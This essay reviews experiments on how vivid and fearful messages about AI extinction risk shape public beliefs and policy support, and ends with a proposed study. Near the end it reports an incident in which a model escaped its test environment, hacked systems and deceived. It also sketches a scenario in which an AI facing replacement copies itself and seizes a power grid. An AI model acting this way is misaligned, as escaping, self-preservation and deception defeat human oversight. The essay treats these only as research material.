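Imagining can also make an event seem less likely. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some read about familiar symptoms such as headaches and muscle aches, and others about vague ones such as an inflamed liver. Trying to imagine having the disease made students think they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were easy to picture, but less likely if they were hard to.

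People may underestimate the risk of an AI takeover simply because it is hard to picture. Jack Shanahan, a retired US general who led the Pentagon's AI center, wrote in praise of Yudkowsky and Soares's book that he was skeptical of extinction but that his skepticism might reflect "a failure of imagination". Vivid writing could correct that error or lead readers to overestimate the risk, and both would feel the same to them.

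In two recent experiments, neither about AI risk, vivid detail both exposed and hid assumptions. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write stories about their own lives after a policy failure. It starts the story from the person's circumstances, then suggests short continuations as they write. In one study, 1,007 Americans wrote about waiting for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding, read an expert's story on the same subject, or used the system to write about something unrelated. In the other, 894 people did the same for a cyberattack on satellites.

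Writing a personal story made the danger feel closer to people's own lives than reading one did, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first study and 0.38 in the second. The effect on their policy views varied more, at 0.16 and 0.54. Many people said the satellite story showed them something they hadn't noticed. About 35% of the substantive comments on what worked mentioned everyday dependence on satellites or other overlooked weak points, such as relying on card and phone payments.

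But the details also gave people something to reject. Every story in the first study included a 14-month wait for an appointment, which was the second most common theme in comments on both what had worked and what hadn't. Some participants accepted that waits can be long but doubted that funding cuts were the cause. In the satellite study, the most common complaint was that the story was implausible, and one participant called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". These complaints didn't stop the stories from changing people's views, since the satellite study drew more of them and changed views more.

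Another complaint is more worrying for writing about AI. About 17% of the critical comments in the satellite study said the story described the disruption without explaining how an attack would cause it or how better security would prevent it. Participants could picture the disaster without knowing the premises that connect it to a policy. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured how close and important the danger felt immediately afterward, but not whether people judged its probability more accurately.

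### Imagining failure on purpose

Imagining failure can also help people find assumptions. In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularized, a team about to start a project imagines that the project has already failed badly. Each person writes down reasons for the failure, and the team uses them to improve the plan.

Part of the benefit is social. Klein describes a project to supply software to military planners, in which one team member said nothing during a long opening meeting. In the premortem, that person pointed out that one program would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field. The developers had already created a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. Asking everyone for reasons to expect failure made it safe to criticize the plan. *AGI Ruin* was just as pessimistic, but its tone apparently had the opposite effect on some readers.

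The evidence usually cited for premortems is weaker than their reputation suggests. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for it by 30%, citing a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. But that study examined how people explain events and how many reasons they give, not whether the reasons were correct. Treating the outcome as certain helped, and placing it in the past rather than the future made little difference.

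In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem by asking 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than other methods did, including listing pros and cons. That is useful if people were overconfident, but the experiment couldn't show whether they were.

A premortem produces many explanations, while most frightening stories give only one, and the people who produce them can change the plan. An AI company could ask its staff to assume that the model it is about to release has caused a disaster, and to explain why. Pessimists could instead assume that superintelligence has existed for twenty years and people are doing well, then explain what went right. They might find that they had assumed some route to safety was impossible without ever arguing that it was.

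Both groups should write down their probabilities before they start. Carroll's participants became more confident in an election result just by imagining it, so anyone who revises an estimate afterward should be able to name a new reason for the change.

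## What do experiments show about frightening messages on AI?

A fear appeal is a message, such as a warning that smoking causes cancer, meant to persuade people by frightening them. Psychologists have studied fear appeals since the 1950s, mostly ones about health and safety. Experiments on fear appeals about AI are recent and few, so this section starts with the older research.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles covering 27,372 people. In each experiment, researchers gave some people a frightening message and others a milder one or none, then measured their attitudes, intentions or behavior.

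On average, the frightening messages moved people in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.35. That is a fairly small effect. The average person who saw a frightening message was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group. Messages worked better if they also assured people that they could do something about the threat and that doing it would help. The confidence interval was 0.31 to 0.55 with such an assurance and 0.13 to 0.29 without one.

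Raising fear from moderate to high made no clear difference. But that comparison rests on only 21 groups of participants, and the interval (−0.34 to 0.24) includes both a modest benefit and a modest harm.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, but *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes opponents who still say that such messages make people defensive and work only in very rare cases. Researchers also have less evidence about what people do than about what they think. Of the 54 articles on vaccination covered in *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, only one measured behavior. In that experiment, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got the vaccine.

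People disagree about whether the danger from superintelligence is real, and nobody can avoid it by changing their own habits, so climate change is a closer comparison than smoking or tetanus. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries, with a control group that read a passage of literature. One kind used "doom and gloom" about the consequences of climate change.

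The gloomy message increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other message. But it seemed to make people do less work on a tedious number-checking task that paid for planting real trees. Time may be part of the reason, since the messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest to get through. The gloomy message also appeared to lower support for climate policies among people who already doubted climate change.

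If frightening messages about AI work the same way, the number of people who share one will be a poor guide to how many skeptics it has persuaded.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Swoboda and colleagues checked the Distraction Argument against evidence on funding and legislation. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of extinction distract individual readers. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States.

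Hoes and Gilardi had participants read either five news headlines with their opening lines or nothing. Depending on the group, the headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, AI's present problems, such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. To keep the style consistent across topics, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people still considered more likely. They even raised ratings of AI's capability of causing present harms by 0.18 points in the first experiment, though the evidence for this effect was weaker in the third.

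In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The drop did not appear in the third and largest experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so an isolated result like this isn't surprising.

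This is the strongest experiment on AI messages so far, but it tests only part of the Distraction Argument. An experiment with five headlines and an immediate questionnaire can't show how years of coverage affect the priorities of editors, foundations and legislators. In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

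Hoes doesn't seem to have wanted to vindicate people who warn of extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, which defends such warnings, criticizes Hoes for contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom" when announcing the results on social media.

### Fearful, hopeful and mixed articles

Headlines contain very little argument. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, a student tested whole articles on 1,200 Americans and posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name Johanna. Three groups each read a different article, and a fourth served as a control. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe because people misuse it or because it gets out of control. The fearful version covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

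The fearful article raised people's estimates of existential risk the most. Its readers were a third as likely as the control group to call the risk extremely low, and 9% of them called it extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. But readers found this article less credible, which limited its effect.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the three didn't differ significantly. An automated summary on the forum reported that the hopeful appeal creates greater support, without mentioning that the difference wasn't significant. The fearful article increased support the most for a proposed six-month pause in some AI development. People who felt hopeful after reading were less likely to favor the pause.

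This early work used one article per condition, so, as a commenter pointed out, some feature of an article other than its emotion could have caused the differences. For example, the hopeful article described ways to reduce the risk, so its readers received information as well as encouragement. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that assurances of this kind make fear appeals work better. Johanna also admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses and struggling to choose the right statistical analysis.

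The drop in credibility is worth following up because credibility ratings can't distinguish between two possible reasons for it. Some readers may have noticed a premise they doubted, which would mean the frightening article had exposed an assumption. Others may just have disliked the tone.

### Before and after a talk at Harvard

An hour-long event allows for much more argument than an article. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections collected in advance, and the audience asked questions afterward. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys taken at the start and end of the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

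The main question asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded". Figures for the probability of doom often leave out this assumption. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. The changes depended heavily on how much people said they already knew about the subject.

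| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The last row describes only two people who lowered their estimates, so it is weak evidence about experts in general. The experts who took part were also self-described.

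The survey had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of sitting in a sympathetic crowd. The audience had chosen to attend, and its typical estimate was already far above the 5% median among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023. The organizers asked about familiarity only at the end, so someone impressed by the talk might have decided that they had known very little beforehand, which would exaggerate the pattern in the table. Soares co-wrote the book and is president of MIRI, so he has an obvious interest in the result.

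Attendees also became more confident in their estimates, and confidence rose most among those with little prior familiarity, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people had gained clarity. That's possible, but a persuasive speaker can also make people more confident without helping them understand the argument better. A newcomer who spends an hour on an argument with several disputed premises could reasonably come away less sure.

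Kestin did challenge one of those premises. He asked whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing and so may understand human values. Kestin and Soares suggest this objection may have meant more to the experts, but the survey had no question about which objections people remembered or which part of the argument those objections challenged.

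Some advocates have used a weaker design, which asks people how much their views have changed. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 79% said they had become more concerned. This kind of question makes it easy for people to give the answer the researcher seems to want. Kestin and Soares at least asked for an estimate each time and calculated the change themselves.

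### Extinction or jobs?

Campaigners mostly want to know which message will get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilize the public and that campaigns should begin with harms closer to home. They say people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and pay less attention to dangers they can't connect to their own lives.

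In October 2025, 1,063 Americans took a survey that tested 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, they saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk had the lowest average score, and it came last or second to last in most demographic groups.

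Forced choices are good for ranking messages, but they don't measure how well any message works on its own, so one that finishes last can still persuade people. Without a control group, the test can't show whether messages about extinction would have no effect, a small one or a large one. Participants also predicted what would move them to act, and nobody checked whether they acted.

Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. The average for mental health fell sharply because of one message, which said that AI was a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". Different messages about extinction might also have changed that theme's score.

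The psychological explanation is less secure than the ranking. Trippenbach and colleagues base the point about death on terror management theory, according to which reminders of mortality make people defend their self-esteem and existing worldview. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested this for messages about AI. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of the theory's predictions about fear appeals that mention death and found support for none of them. This weakens the explanation but doesn't refute it, because those appeals were mostly about personal dangers and not the end of humanity.

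A more recent poll supports the narrower claim that people can believe in the danger without making it a priority. In May and June, Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, surveyed 3,008 registered American voters. About 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. "Don't care" may be unfair to some of these voters, who might think extinction is centuries away or that no politician could prevent it. Either belief would be a hidden assumption connecting the risk to their priorities, and each would need a different reply.

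*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message-research firm Engagious, recommends a compromise in which a message starts with present problems and works up to future ones. In July and August, the firm ran two rounds of tests with groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they were reacting.

In the first round, the script supported its warning of catastrophe by citing the heads of AI companies, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a real incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked into other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident,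 and Engagious reports that many were horrified and no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering.

The incident is good evidence that a model can get past the controls around it, but it doesn't show that a more capable model would try to take over the world, or that it would succeed. The reported reactions don't show whether participants who began to find catastrophe plausible also accepted those further premises or concluded only that the risk deserved attention.

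Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for instance by adding an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. The report gives no scores or number of participants, so readers can't judge how large the effect was. It also describes the arguments in the optimistic script as weak, so doing better than that script is not much of a test.

In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies, such as government testing of AI systems and a required "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The risk of catastrophe therefore wasn't a crux for these people on these policies.

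Both groups have a stake in their conclusions. Trippenbach and colleagues work for a foundation, a communications agency and a think tank, and they say they want to mobilize the public. Engagious earns money by advising on messages, and it wrote its report for people who want to win support for safety rules. The report doesn't name a client. The findings may still be right, but both groups were looking for effective messages, and a message can be effective without helping anyone evaluate the argument.

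The strategy of starting with nearer harms also depends on public anger about jobs or chatbots leading to general measures, such as safety tests and independent audits, that would reduce catastrophic risks too. Trippenbach and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and warn that this anger might produce only age limits or other superficial fixes. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar objection to campaigning on milder issues.

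### How could an experiment test whether readers see the assumptions?

These studies measured concern, estimates of risk, support for policies, or willingness to act. None tested whether readers could name the assumptions an argument depends on. A reader's estimate of risk might rise from 20% to 50% because they examined every premise and found it stronger than expected, or because they accepted the premises without noticing them, and the data would not distinguish the two.

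An experiment could tell them apart by varying how vivid a text is and whether it states its assumptions. Each participant would read one version of one scenario. Here is a short example in which an AI avoids being replaced.

| | Assumptions unstated | Assumptions stated |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | An AI that manages a company's computers learns that it will be replaced. It copies itself to another network and later takes control of the power grid. | The plain text, followed by: "This could happen only if the AI cared about events after its replacement, had a way to copy itself, and went unnoticed until it was too late to stop." |
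| Vivid | At 3 a.m., Priya's screen goes dark, then the office, then the city. The AI she was due to replace on Monday had left the building weeks ago. | The vivid text, followed by the same sentence. |

The real texts would be longer. All versions of a scenario would describe the same events, give the same probability of disaster and be about the same length, with neutral details added to the plain version where needed. Researchers could avoid the problem of having one article per condition by writing ten pessimistic scenarios and ten optimistic ones, such as a story in which engineers catch a dangerous AI in time, with four versions of each, for a total of 80 texts. The optimistic scenarios would show whether any problem comes from pessimism or from storytelling in general.

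Participants would estimate the probability of the type of outcome described, before and after reading. They should all answer in the same format, because according to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, an AI-written summary of a survey of about 570 people, whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons affected both their first estimates and how much those estimates changed.

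Next, in the new part of the experiment, participants would first write down, in their own words, what has to be true for the scenario to turn out as described. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a partial precedent, in which participants wrote about AI before and after reading a briefing packet, and GPT-5.4 marked language that treated AI as human. In the proposed experiment, people who don't know which version a participant read should check the scoring, because language models sometimes count a restatement of the conclusion as a premise, as they did with Marc Andreessen's argument.

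Next, participants would see a list of ten statements and pick the ones the scenario depends on. Five would be real assumptions, and five would be decoys, such as "the AI is conscious". The score would be the number of real assumptions chosen minus the number of decoys chosen. Picking all ten would score zero, the same as picking none, so people couldn't do well just by being suspicious of everything.

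The last task would test whether people can use what they have noticed. Researchers would ask them to suppose that one statement is false, then estimate again how likely the scenario's ending is. A reader who understands the example should lower the estimate a lot when supposing that the AI doesn't care what happens after it is replaced, but hardly at all when supposing that it isn't conscious.

If readers of the vivid versions gave higher probabilities but were no better, or were worse, at identifying the assumptions, that would be evidence that vivid writing can persuade people without showing them what the conclusion depends on. If they were better at identifying the assumptions, critics of vivid writing would have to explain why. If adding one sentence eliminated the difference, writers could keep their stories and state the assumptions afterward.

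The experiment would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups. Four versions of the pessimistic scenarios and four of the optimistic ones make eight groups, or about 3,200 people. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that for their third experiment alone.

The hardest part would be agreeing on the correct answers. Amodei and his critics couldn't agree on whether the case for catastrophe assumes a single goal. A panel of pessimists and optimists should therefore settle the answers for each scenario before anyone collects data, and leave out any statement they can't agree on. Questions about assumptions may also prompt people to think of ones they hadn't noticed while reading, so the probability questions should come first. A separate group should answer only the probability questions, immediately and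 again two weeks later, to show whether the effect of a vivid story lasts.
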